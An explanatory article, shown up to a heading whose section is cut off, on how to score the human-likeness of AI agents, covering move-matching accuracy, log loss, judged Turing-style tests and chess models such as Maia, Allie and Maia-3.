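# Measuring how human-like an AI agent's behaviour is

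## What human-like behaviour means and three ways of scoring it

Human-likeness is the degree to which an artificial agent acts as people do in the same situations. The agent may be a chess program, a video game character, a simulated robot hand or a statistical model of volunteers' choices in a psychology experiment. Researchers score human-likeness in several ways, and an agent can score well on one measure but poorly on another. For example, a chess program may predict human moves very well but still seem like a machine to its opponent. A bot may also fool its opponents without being able to predict well what any of them would do next.

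The definitions in use are loose. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, quote two from earlier work on games. One is behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a human player's, and the other is behaviour that gives the feeling that a human player is in control. Both assume that there is a single human way of playing. As Świechowski and Ślęzak point out, children, pensioners, amateurs and professionals play the same game very differently. A claim of human-likeness therefore means little until somebody says which humans the agent is being compared with. In practice, they are usually the people who produced the data, such as those who played fast chess on one website in one year.

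### Human-like, skilled, liked

An agent can equal people's results without acting as they do, because accuracy measures how often it errs but not which cases it gets wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, which introduced the Maia models of human chess moves, observe that a person and a program with the same accuracy may still make very different decisions. If a doctor and a program each misread ten of the same hundred scans, they may well have no errors in common.

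Skill can even count against an agent. In a tactical war game that Świechowski and Ślęzak studied, the computer player had two units left, one of which stood in the line of fire to its opponent's last unit. The program shot anyway, killed its own unit and the enemy's, and won the match. This was sound play, but people rarely do it because they avoid harming their own side. People also do things that a program built to win would not, such as running in patterns to draw shapes with a trail of ice. Skill still affects whether an agent looks human, and Świechowski and Ślęzak expect that observers would reject both extremely weak and extremely strong agents.

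Whether people like an agent is also separate from how human-like it is. A teammate who wanders off to look at the scenery is behaving in a very human way, but plenty of players would prefer a dull bot that stays at its post. Świechowski and Ślęzak argue that believable characters make games more immersive and entertaining. They may be right, but testing that claim requires asking players about their enjoyment.

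There are several reasons to measure how human-like an agent's behaviour is. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg hope that programs which outplay people could assist, inform or teach them. But such programs approach problems so differently that their advice can be hard to learn from, or even dangerous to follow. A model that predicts what a person at a given level will do next is a first step towards closing that gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists more uses for such a model: opponents that play like people, tutoring tools, and a picture of how players change as they improve. Game studios can also use simulated players to test a game before real ones arrive, and sites that ban bots need to know what distinguishes bots from human users.

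### Scoring a policy against recorded actions

All of the agents above have a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. If an agent always does the same thing in a given situation, its policy gives that action probability 1. The most direct way to get a human-like policy is imitation learning, in which developers train the policy to reproduce recorded human actions.

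There are three kinds of score. Move-matching accuracy is the share of recorded human decisions in which the policy's most probable action is the one the person took. Likelihood scores use the probability that the policy gave to the person's action, whether or not it was the most probable one. In judged tests, people, or a classifier standing in for them, decide whether the behaviour comes from a human or a machine, without comparing it to recorded decisions.

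For the first two families, suppose the records contain N decisions. In situation sᵢ a person took action aᵢ, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Then:

accuracy = (1/N) × the number of decisions in which aᵢ has the highest π(a | sᵢ)

expected accuracy = (1/N) × Σ π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

log-likelihood = (1/N) × Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Log-likelihood is zero at best and otherwise negative, so researchers often flip the sign and report log loss, or cross-entropy, where lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

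One small case will serve for all of these scores. In some position, people play A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Here is how four policies score against a large number of people facing that position:

| Policy (A / B / C) | Accuracy | Expected accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (100 / 0 / 0) | 50% | 0.50 | infinite |
| Overconfident (80 / 12 / 8) | 50% | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Human proportions (50 / 30 / 20) | 50% | 0.38 | 1.03 |
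| Nearly even (36 / 32 / 32) | 50% | 0.34 | 1.08 |

### Accuracy and its ceiling

All four policies have the same accuracy because accuracy depends only on how often people choose a policy's most probable action. That action is A in all four, and people play A half the time. Accuracy therefore does not distinguish a policy that matches the human proportions exactly from one that never plays B.

Accuracy also cannot exceed 50% here for any policy that sees only this position, because half the people chose something other than the most popular move. Two people drawn at random from this population both play A with probability 0.5 × 0.5, both play B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 and both play C with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so they choose the same move 38% of the time. The robot that always plays A matches a person 50% of the time, twelve points more often than another person does. High accuracy therefore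 shows that a model is good at picking the most popular move, which is different from behaving like a member of the population.

Economists have run into the same ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that 55% accuracy would be a striking success at predicting whether a stock will rise or fall from its past returns, and a miserable failure at predicting the movement of the Earth. What remains wrong even under the best possible rule is the irreducible error. They propose to report how much of the achievable improvement a model achieves, and their name for this is completeness:

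completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − irreducible error)

Suppose a model scores 45% over many positions like the A/B/C one. Random guessing among three moves scores 33% and the ceiling is 50%, so the model is 70% complete, even though 45% looks poor on its own. Raw error and completeness can also differ widely in real data. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the best model they used for how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete, while a standard theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete despite a large raw error.

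The ceiling depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the 50/30/20 split comes from two equal groups: experts, who play A, B and C in proportions 80/10/10, and beginners, who play them in proportions 20/50/30. A model that is given the player's group can predict A for experts and B for beginners, and it will be right 65% of the time instead of 50%. The gain comes entirely from the extra information, since the players behave as they did before. Similarly, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that a model which outputs one move per position cannot be near-perfect at every skill level, because players of different strength play different moves. The recent chess models therefore take the players' ratings as inputs, and several also take the preceding positions.

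Estimating the ceiling is harder than defining it. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that predicts, for each distinct situation in the data, what people most often did in it. This requires many observations per situation. A laboratory experiment with a few dozen gambles can supply them, but chess positions past the opening seldom recur. For chess, the accuracy of the best model to date therefore gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. Monroe and colleagues report 57.1% accuracy on 884,049 positions from human games, up from a previous best of 55.9%. The ceiling on those positions is therefore at least about 57%, but it could be 60% or 80%.

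Accuracies measured on different sets of situations therefore can't be compared directly. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested a chess model that people steer with written prompts. The same model scored 71% on positions where the prompt named the opening and 55% on a standard set of positions from rapid games.

Scoring also needs a rule for ties, since a model may give several actions the same top probability. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), which compared models with people's play in 41 games, draws one of the tied moves at random and averages over 100 repetitions. Always picking the first tied move on a list would make the score depend partly on the list's order.

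### Scores that use the whole probability

Expected accuracy seems to fix this by giving credit for the probability the agent puts on the human's move, even when it ranks another move higher. It measures how often the agent would match people if it drew its moves at random from its own policy. A policy that chooses moves in the same proportions as people scores 0.38, the same rate at which two people match.

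In the table, the policy that gets the proportions right scores 0.38, lower than the overconfident one (0.45) and the robot (0.50). Expected accuracy in this position equals 0.5 times the probability on A, plus 0.3 times that on B, plus 0.2 times that on C. Every percentage point that a policy shifts from C to A therefore raises the score by 0.003, and the score is highest when all the probability is on A. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, analyse this rule as the linear score and warn that it "encourages overprediction at the modes", the modes being the most likely outcomes.

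A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no forecast beats the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Expected accuracy is not proper. Plain accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because the true proportions get the best possible 50% and so does any other forecast with A on top. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the policy with the human proportions has the lowest log loss in the table. The Brier score, which uses squared differences, is also strictly proper, among others, but it depends on how the policy spread its remaining probability over the moves nobody played. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the logarithmic score is the only proper rule, up to adding and multiplying by constants, that depends only on the probability given to what happened.

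Log loss has a floor above zero for the same reason that accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. In the example the floor is 1.03 nats, the entropy of the human choices, and it measures how unpredictable people are in that position. Whatever a policy loses beyond the floor is the KL divergence between the human proportions and the policy's. This is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when they are the same:

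KL divergence = Σ q(a) × ln( q(a) / π(a) )

where q(a) is the share of people who take action a. The overconfident policy's divergence is 0.22 nats, the difference between 1.25 and 1.03. The nearly even policy, which has learned almost nothing about people beyond the fact that A is slightly more popular, is only 0.05 nats off. Differences that look tiny in log loss can matter, and a log loss on its own is as hard to read as an accuracy without a ceiling.

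*Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that a single human action to which the policy gave probability zero makes the average log loss infinite. This happened to the robot, and it will happen sooner or later to any agent that always plays one fixed move. Researchers can give the other moves a little probability before scoring, but the result then depends on how much they give. The robot's log loss is 2.31 nats if it gives B and C 1% each, and about 3.45 if it gives them 0.1% each. For programs that output one move and no probabilities, accuracy is often the only meaningful score of the two.

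The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Siu and Istead compared Allie, an earlier model of human chess play, with UniMaia-Aux, a version of their own model that had further training on timing data. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, Allie had the higher accuracy (56.0% against 54.9%), but UniMaia-Aux had the higher expected accuracy (0.443 against 0.435). Siu and Istead suggest that the training on timing data improved the model's calibration, the agreement between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. They may be right, but expected accuracy is weak evidence for this because a model can also raise that score by becoming more overconfident, and log loss would have been a better check.

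All of these are usually open-loop scores, meaning the policy is given situations from human records one at a time, and its actions don't affect which situations come next. In closed-loop scoring, the agent acts on its own for a whole episode, so small deviations can add up. The researcher then scores the result, for example by trajectory distance, which measures how far the agent's path lies from recorded human paths.

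### Asking judges

Computing accuracy or log loss doesn't require anyone to watch the agent. Siu and Istead concede that their benchmarks may not fully reflect how human the model seems to people during a game. Judged tests measure that impression directly.

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out whether each is a person or a computer. The computer does well to the extent that the interrogator cannot tell.

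Later researchers applied the idea to video games, beginning with BotPrize, a contest in which players judged bots inside a shooting game. Judges may label one player at a time or pick the more human of two samples. Some studies report a detection rate, the share of trials in which judges correctly identify the machine. BotPrize used a humanness rating, the share of judgements about a player that were "human".

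Each of these numbers needs a reference point. If every trial shows one person and one bot and the judge must say which is which, guessing is right 50% of the time. When judges label players one at a time, the chance level depends on the share of bots. If 80% of the players are bots, a judge who always answers "bot" is right 80% of the time. That judge also detects every bot, so a detection rate means little without the rate at which judges mistake people for bots.

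Humanness ratings should be compared with the ratings real people receive, which are well below 100%. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study of the fighting game *Street Fighter IV* in which the best human player scored 0.67 for human-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1. The new bot scored 0.64, which is mediocre compared with a perfect 1 but close to the human's score. The baseline bots scored about 0.3.

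The chance level matters just as much when the judge is a program. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell people from bots in their war game, using 93,195 match logs, nearly all from matches between two bots. With two players per match, under 3% of the players were people, so answering "bot" every time would have been right more than 97% of the time. They sensibly reported an F1 score instead of accuracy. For the human class, this score combines the share of "human" verdicts that were correct (87%) with the share of humans the network found (81%), giving about 0.84. The main reported score, 0.92, averages this with the same measure for bots, and is higher because bots were so easy to recognise.

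Then there is the error margin. Suppose judges give n verdicts and k of them are correct. The observed rate is p = k/n, and the 95% margin around it is roughly

± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 28 correct out of 50, the rate is 56% and the margin is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. With 560 correct out of 1,000, the rate is the same but the margin is 3 points, which rules out the 50% expected from guessing. The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. Fifty verdicts from five judges carry less information than one verdict from each of fifty judges, because each judge's ten verdicts depend on the same skill. The approximation is also inaccurate when n is small or when p is close to 0 or 1.

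Move-matching scores have margins like these too. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the paper that introduced Allie, reports that the model's accuracy is 55.7% (plus or minus 0.1) over all moves and 70.4% (plus or minus 4.1) on en passant, a rare kind of pawn capture. The language model GPT-3.5 scored 71.4% on the same captures, but with margins that wide, the one-point gap is no reason to prefer either model.

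The interval around 28 out of 50 includes 50%, but it also includes 65%, so the result does not show that judges cannot tell the agent from a person. In a small enough study, almost any bot will seem "indistinguishable from human". For example, if judges really spot the machine in 60% of trials, a test with 50 verdicts at the usual 5% significance level would detect this only about one time in four. Raising the odds to four in five takes roughly 200 verdicts.

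To show that any difference is too small to matter, researchers must state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough verdicts for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. If the limit is 45% to 55% correct, this takes about 385 verdicts, even when exactly half are correct.

Even with a large sample, the results may mean little if the judges had nothing to go on. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that a Tic-Tac-Toe player has so few options that human and machine play can hardly differ, so passing there is weak evidence that a bot is human-like. The viewing angle can matter too. They cite a study in which judges assessed bots more accurately from a third-person view than through the player's own eyes.

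## Maia: predicting the moves of chess players

Chess suits move-matching accuracy better than most human activities. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, the websites recorded every move, and each player has a rating that measures strength. Programs have also outplayed the best humans since about 2005, so lack of skill does not explain a program's failure to play like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess for these reasons in their 2020 study, in which they tried to predict what a player of a given strength would do in a given position.

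### How the 2020 test works

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website. Its ratings are similar to Elo ratings. They go up with wins and down with losses, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent should win about three games in four. The average rating was 1525 at the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted games into rating bins 100 points wide and kept only games between players in the same bin. They then drew 10,000 test games from each of nine bins, from 1100 to 1900.

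The test sets exclude the fastest games, which give each player a minute or less in total, because players in those games often care more about the clock than about good moves. They also exclude the first ten half-moves of each game (five by each side), since players know many openings by heart. Every move by a player with under 30 seconds left is excluded too, to avoid moves that people make more or less at random. About 500,000 positions remained in each test set. The score therefore covers only games between players of similar strength, after the memorised opening and before the clock runs low.

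Maia is a family of nine neural networks, one for each bin, each trained on 12 million games. The design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg replaced the self-play games with human ones and trained the networks to predict the move the person made. Each network receives the current position and the previous twelve half-moves. It does not search through possible continuations, because search lowered its accuracy.

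They compared Maia with two engines, programs built to win. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, looks ahead a set number of half-moves, called its depth. Leela Chess Zero is an open copy of AlphaZero, and they tested it at eight stages of its training, from weak to extremely strong. These are some of the results:

| Program | Best accuracy | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
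| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version shown | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version shown | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Maia's lowest accuracy on these nine test sets was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This matched the best result of either engine. Each Maia network is most accurate near the rating it was trained on, usually one bin higher, and becomes less accurate in both directions.

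The 1900 network loses only seven points of accuracy when it predicts players rated 1100, even though the usual Elo formula gives those players an expected score of about 1% against someone rated 1900. The 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move in 65% of positions. Many positions have one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, and players of all levels find it. Every program in the study predicted moves more accurately when one move was much stronger than the rest, but Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in obvious positions as in difficult ones.

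### Why weakened engines don't play like weak players

Chess websites usually make an engine beatable by limiting its search depth. With the right limit, an engine wins and loses against 1500-rated players about as often as another 1500-rated player would, but limiting depth generally didn't make Stockfish better at matching human moves. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players, and the strongest versions did best at almost every player level. The strongest version available is therefore usually the best Stockfish for predicting a fairly weak player's moves, even though it plays far better than that player.

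A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a beginner finds the best move in half of all positions and otherwise makes one of ten equally likely mistakes. An engine that always plays the best move matches the beginner 50% of the time. If the engine is weakened until it also finds the best move only half the time, and its mistakes are independent of the beginner's, both play the best move in 25% of positions. Both make a mistake in another 25%, and they make the same mistake one time in ten, which adds 2.5%. The engine now plays as well as the beginner, but its match rate has fallen from 50% to 27.5%.

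Versions of Leela from early in its training played badly and matched people's moves badly. Stockfish matched people more often at depth 1 than at depth 5, and depths 11, 13 and 15 scored almost the same despite large differences in strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish gets weaker in ways largely unrelated to how people get weaker. Maia, by contrast, partly predicts which mistakes people make. Like all the programs, it was less accurate on bad moves than on good ones, but it predicted even serious blunders better than Leela almost everywhere.

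### Maia-2 and coherence across ratings

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating to the next. In the same position, the 1300 network may choose the right move, the 1400 network a terrible one and the 1500 network the right one again. People don't improve like that, and a tutor that relied on such predictions would give strange advice. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a single network on 169 million games, with both players' ratings as inputs.

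The test of coherence is whether the probability a model gives to the correct move in a position rises with every step up in rating. If it does, the model treats the position monotonically. Maia-2 did so in about 27% of 100,000 positions, and the original Maia in about 1%. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicted a worse move up to some rating and the best move from there on. The original Maia did this in about 17%.

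The difference on the first count is huge, but coherence is a different kind of evidence from accuracy, because the test doesn't check whether people find the correct move more often as their ratings rise. A model that slightly raised the probability of that move at each rating step would pass in every position, whatever people do. Stronger players may not be more likely to find the correct move in every position. A beginner might take a piece without thinking and be right, where a better player suspects a trap and declines. Tang and colleagues allow for this, and say they designed the network to encourage coherence without forcing it.

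Some of the original Maia's variation between levels was probably noise, because the network for each level was trained separately. The 1100 and 1300 networks, only 200 rating points apart, predict different moves in 21% of positions. In Maia-2, changing the player's own rating, even across the whole range, changes the predicted move at most 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating does so at most 6% of the time.

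Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 had an average accuracy of 53.25% over three groups of players, against 51.39% for the best single Maia network. Choosing the best of the three Maia networks they list for each group raises Maia's average to 52.43%, which reduces Maia-2's lead from almost two points to about 0.8. Perplexity improved more clearly, averaging 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best Maia network. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, and a value of 4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely moves.

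### Allie and Maia-3

Allie, the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treats a game as a language model treats a text. It reads the sequence of moves so far, together with the players' ratings and the time limit, and predicts the next move. It learned from 91 million games of blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Its test set of 884,049 positions, which applies the same kind of filters as the 2020 study, has become a common yardstick. Monroe and colleagues used it for Maia-3, the model of May 2026, so that the whole line of models now has scores on the same positions:

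| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 points. Maia-2 leads the original Maia, using the best-suited network each time, by only 0.4 points here. Maia-2 was trained on slower games, which may have lowered its score. GPT-3.5 scores higher than both, although it was not built for chess.

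Maia-3 treats the 64 squares as separate units and learns which squares are relevant to each other in the current position, for example because a rook could move between them. This makes it much more efficient than Allie. For very strong players, it is up to 5 points more accurate than earlier models without search, but at low and middle ratings accuracy seems stuck at around 50%. Making the network larger also improves accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

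### What past positions reveal

A chess position contains nearly everything a perfect player needs to choose a move. How the pieces got there matters only for a few rules, such as the one on repeated positions. If people chose moves the same way, earlier positions would not help predict their moves.

Earlier moves help predict a player's next move. The original Maia gained about 3 percentage points from the preceding twelve half-moves. The 2020 study describes this input and measures its effect, though later papers sometimes list Maia as a model without history. Tang and colleagues dropped history from Maia-2 to save computation, and called its effects on human decisions "anecdotally small". Monroe and colleagues later tested this directly with their small model, which scored 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% with seven past positions added. That 1.4-point gain is larger than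 the large Maia-3's lead over Allie.

There are at least two possible explanations. People may stick to plans, so a player who has just moved two pieces towards the enemy king will probably bring a third. Or past moves may give the model information about the player that a rating leaves out, since two players rated 1200 can have very different habits. Monroe and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The gain is largest at low ratings, where they think play is least consistent and information about the player is most useful.

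Increasing the history from seven past positions to 31 gave no further benefit. This fits less well with the idea that the history helps mainly by revealing who the player is, since a longer record contains more of that player's decisions and should help more. A benefit that stops after seven half-moves looks more like the effect of short-range plans, or of people reacting to what the opponent just did. A network with 5 million parameters may also be too small to pick up a player's style from a longer record. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, people choose differently in the same position depending on what came before.

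### Two scores, two rankings

The same change to a model can make it seem less human-like when measured by accuracy but more human-like when measured by expected accuracy. Siu and Istead trained UniMaia further on timing data to produce UniMaia-Aux. On Allie's blitz benchmark, this lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 54.7% but raised expected accuracy from 0.422 to 0.438.

The ranking of different models can also depend on whether they are compared by accuracy or expected accuracy. Allie has higher accuracy than UniMaia-Aux in every ordinary move-prediction test that included both. On expected accuracy, the order reverses in the large test on rapid games discussed earlier, but Allie is still ahead on blitz. On a small sample of 11,225 positions from the original Maia test, the two have nearly equal expected accuracy (0.449 and 0.448).

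The results of Tang and colleagues contain a similar oddity. For players rated up to 1600, the Maia network trained on 1100-rated players had higher accuracy than the one trained on 1900-rated players (51.5% against 48.5%), but the 1900 network had better perplexity (4.44 against 5.05). The accuracy and perplexity figures come from different positions, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The better score depends on how the program will choose its moves. In its games on Lichess, the basic version of Allie picked moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, so expected accuracy is the relevant score. Its expected accuracy on blitz was 0.44, well below Allie's headline accuracy.

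### The moves that the filters remove

Since 2020, most of these tests have excluded moves made in time trouble, as has the training of the Maia models. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) included these moves in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two networks of Maia-3's medium design on games that included very fast ones. One network received both players' clocks, the time limit and the time spent on recent moves, while the other received zeros instead. The test set had almost 1.5 million moves from May 2026.

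Over all moves, the network with the clock was only slightly more accurate (56.2% against 55.5%). When players had less than 5% of their time left, the gap grew to 2.45 points (59.1% against 56.6%).

Engines can measure how far a move falls short of the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 of these units per move when they had plenty of time, and 136 when they had almost none. Without the clock as an input, the network played worse than people who had plenty of time and about 15 units per move better than people who had almost none. One would expect this from a policy that has no information about time pressure and so averages over relaxed and hurried players.

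Dziwniel and Lu then checked whether the clock itself was responsible, since positions in time trouble also tend to be different positions. They kept the boards fixed and changed only the time information. On boards where people were short of time, people blundered in 11.6% of cases, the network with the true clock in 11.4%, and the network without a clock in 9.5%. When the first network was given a false clock showing plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. This is strong evidence that the clock input affects how often the network blunders. The Maia models were not trained on positions in time trouble, so they may well be even further from human play in those positions.

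The results also cast doubt on the reason for the filter, which was that people move at random when short of time. Both networks predicted the removed moves better than moves made with plenty of time, so the removed moves are far from random. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because time trouble usually comes late in a game, when there may be fewer sensible options.

Move-matching accuracy also ignores how long a move takes. A program that always moves instantly gets the same score as one that hesitates where people do, if they choose the same moves. Allie predicts thinking time as well, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports a correlation of 0.70 between its predictions and the time people took, although the predictions tend to be too short. The clock matters a great deal for predicting thinking time. In severe time trouble, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average.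 Dziwniel and Lu's network with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, while their network without it predicted 3.1. A bot that took that long could lose the game on time and would look odd to its opponent.

The score also doesn't measure whether a model resigns when a person would. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the player had played on.

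### Players as individuals

Players with the same rating play differently, and a Maia model trained on all 1500-rated players doesn't capture those differences. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the Maia network for 1900-rated players and trained it further on one person's games. They did this separately for hundreds of people, many of whom had played over 20,000 games each. Accuracy on a person's moves rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, for both good moves and blunders, although the researchers had expected little benefit. Starting from a different Maia network made hardly any difference, so the player's own games evidently mattered more than the rating of the players the network was first trained on.

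The personal models can also identify an unknown player from their moves in 100 games, by finding the player whose model best predicts those moves. With 400 candidates, this method was right 98% of the time. It worked nearly as well on the later parts of games, where most positions are new, so the models had not simply memorised each player's favourite openings. The method could also identify players from their mistakes alone.

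McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built a system that only identifies players. It turns a set of games into a list of numbers that represents the player's style, and compares players by these numbers. Given 100 games, it identified the player from a pool of thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents a method for the majority of players, who have played fewer than 20,000 games. The method first matches a new player to well-documented "prototype" players with similar habits, then adjusts the result using the few games available.

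A model of the average player can therefore be highly accurate without resembling any particular person. That may not matter for a sparring partner of a certain strength. But a coach needs to know what a particular student will get wrong, and for that purpose 4 points is a lot, since the gap between Maia and engines that don't try to imitate people is not much larger.

### Has anyone measured the ceiling?

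Nobody appears to have published a measured ceiling on how accurately chess moves can be predicted. Tang and colleagues say only that it is far below 100%, because even a single player won't always make the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues come closest to giving a number. They suggest that accuracy levels off at about 50% for low and middle ratings, which they infer from the small gains that better models bring there. They leave open whether the ceiling keeps rising with players' strength or drops again above a rating of 2600.

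A plateau in accuracy is weak evidence of a limit, however, because all the models on it may lack the same information. The personal models gained 4 percentage points with the same kind of network and the same boards, just from information about who was playing. Adding clock times also improved predictions when players were short of time. About 50% may be close to the limit for a model given only the position, the recent moves and two ratings, but models with more information can do better.

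Some positions recur often enough to measure the ceiling directly, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied blunders in positions that hundreds of players had faced. But the recurring positions are probably mostly openings, which the accuracy tests exclude. Even in one player's games, fewer than 10% of positions at the twentieth half-move appear in both the training and the test games.

### How averaging removes mistakes

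Suppose that in every position 60% of the players at some level find the right move, while the other 40% make various mistakes. Over 40 such positions, the average player makes 16 mistakes, while a model that always plays the most common move makes none and is therefore much stronger than the players it imitates. The model also predicts their moves with 60% accuracy, the highest possible for this population, so accuracy does not reveal the difference in strength.

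If most players at a level fall into a trap, the model falls into it every time. The vote removes only the mistakes that differ from player to player. These mistakes are informative, since the personal models could be used to tell players apart by them.

How much strength this adds in practice is harder to say. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* compares a version of Allie that draws its moves at random from its probabilities with one that always plays the top move. Against opponents rated 1100, the random version performed like a player rated 1134 and the top-move version like one rated 1799. However, the top-move version was set to imitate players rated 2500, while the random version was set to its opponent's level. The comparison is fairer against opponents rated 2500, where both versions had about the same setting. The top-move version performed at 2260 and the random version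 at 2136, a difference of 124 points.

Neither version came close to the 2500-rated players it was imitating. A vote helps only if the most popular move is the right one and the network can work out which move that is. Strong players find many of their moves by calculating ahead, and Allie without search blundered pieces in ways that such players don't. At lower levels, a model can play better than the people it learned from. The Allie paper cites earlier work in which a model trained on human games did so once the researchers lowered its sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely moves.

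Drawing moves at random restores roughly the right number of mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu drew moves from their networks this way and scored them for quality. With the clock as an input, the average loss stayed within a few hundredths of a pawn of the human figure. But the mistakes are still a mixture of those made by everyone at that rating. A real player who overlooks knight attacks will tend to keep overlooking them, whereas the model may miss one knight attack and then make a mistake typical of a different player.

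## Search tied to human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

The Maia network for 1900-rated players predicts their moves better than any ordinary engine, but it doesn't play as well as they do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) cite its Lichess ratings, which are clearly below theirs in all but the very fastest games, where people have little time to calculate. The weakest Maia network, helped by averaging, seems to outplay the people it imitates, but as the training players get stronger, the networks improve much less than the players do. In Go, networks trained on top players' games have only reached a middling expert level on online servers.

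Programs that learn from self-play can play well without playing like humans. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. The three versions matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professionals' moves, while a network trained on professional games matched 57.8%. To build an agent that was both strong and human-like, the researchers let a program search ahead but penalised it for departing from human play.

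### The penalty

Let τ be a policy trained by imitation learning, which Jacob and colleagues call the anchor policy. The search looks for the policy π with the highest value of

utility = expected result of π − λ × KL divergence between π and τ

The number λ sets the price. When λ is large, the penalty dominates and the agent plays almost exactly like the imitation policy. When λ is small, the agent plays whatever the search rates highest, however odd it would look to a person. For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form:

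π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the result that the search expects from action a. Take the earlier position in which people play A, B and C in proportions 50/30/20, and suppose the search expects A to win 45% of the time, B 55% and C 35%. The formula gives these policies:

| λ | A | B | C | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 46.0% |
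| 1 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 50.3% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 55.0% |

Below a λ of about 0.2, B overtakes A as the most probable move, and accuracy in this position drops from 50% to 30%. The imitation policy already matches the human proportions exactly here, so search can only make the predictions worse. Search can improve predictions only where the imitation policy mispredicts human moves, for example when the point of a move becomes clear only three moves later. Many players will work that out and play the move, but a network that evaluates the position without searching ahead gives it too little probability.

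### How the penalty enters Monte Carlo tree search

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero. The program starts from the current position and follows one line of play, choosing at each step the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a in that position, N is the total for all moves there, and c is the exploration constant, usually written c_puct. When the line reaches a new position, a network estimates who is winning, and the program updates the average result Q of every move in that line. After 50 passes, each move's share of the visits becomes the agent's policy.

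The second term is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play and that the search has rarely tried. With a very large c, the bonus outweighs the results and the visits follow the human proportions. With a very small c, the visits go to the move with the best results. Jacob and colleagues draw on a 2020 proof by Grill and colleagues that this procedure approximately solves a penalised problem like the one above, with c in the role of λ. By the formula in their appendix, λ is roughly c divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the same c keeps a long search less close to human play than a short one. (Their main text multiplies by the square root, which looks like a mistake.) The two versions also measure the KL divergence in opposite directions, but the researchers report that this made little practical difference.

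### Results in chess and Go

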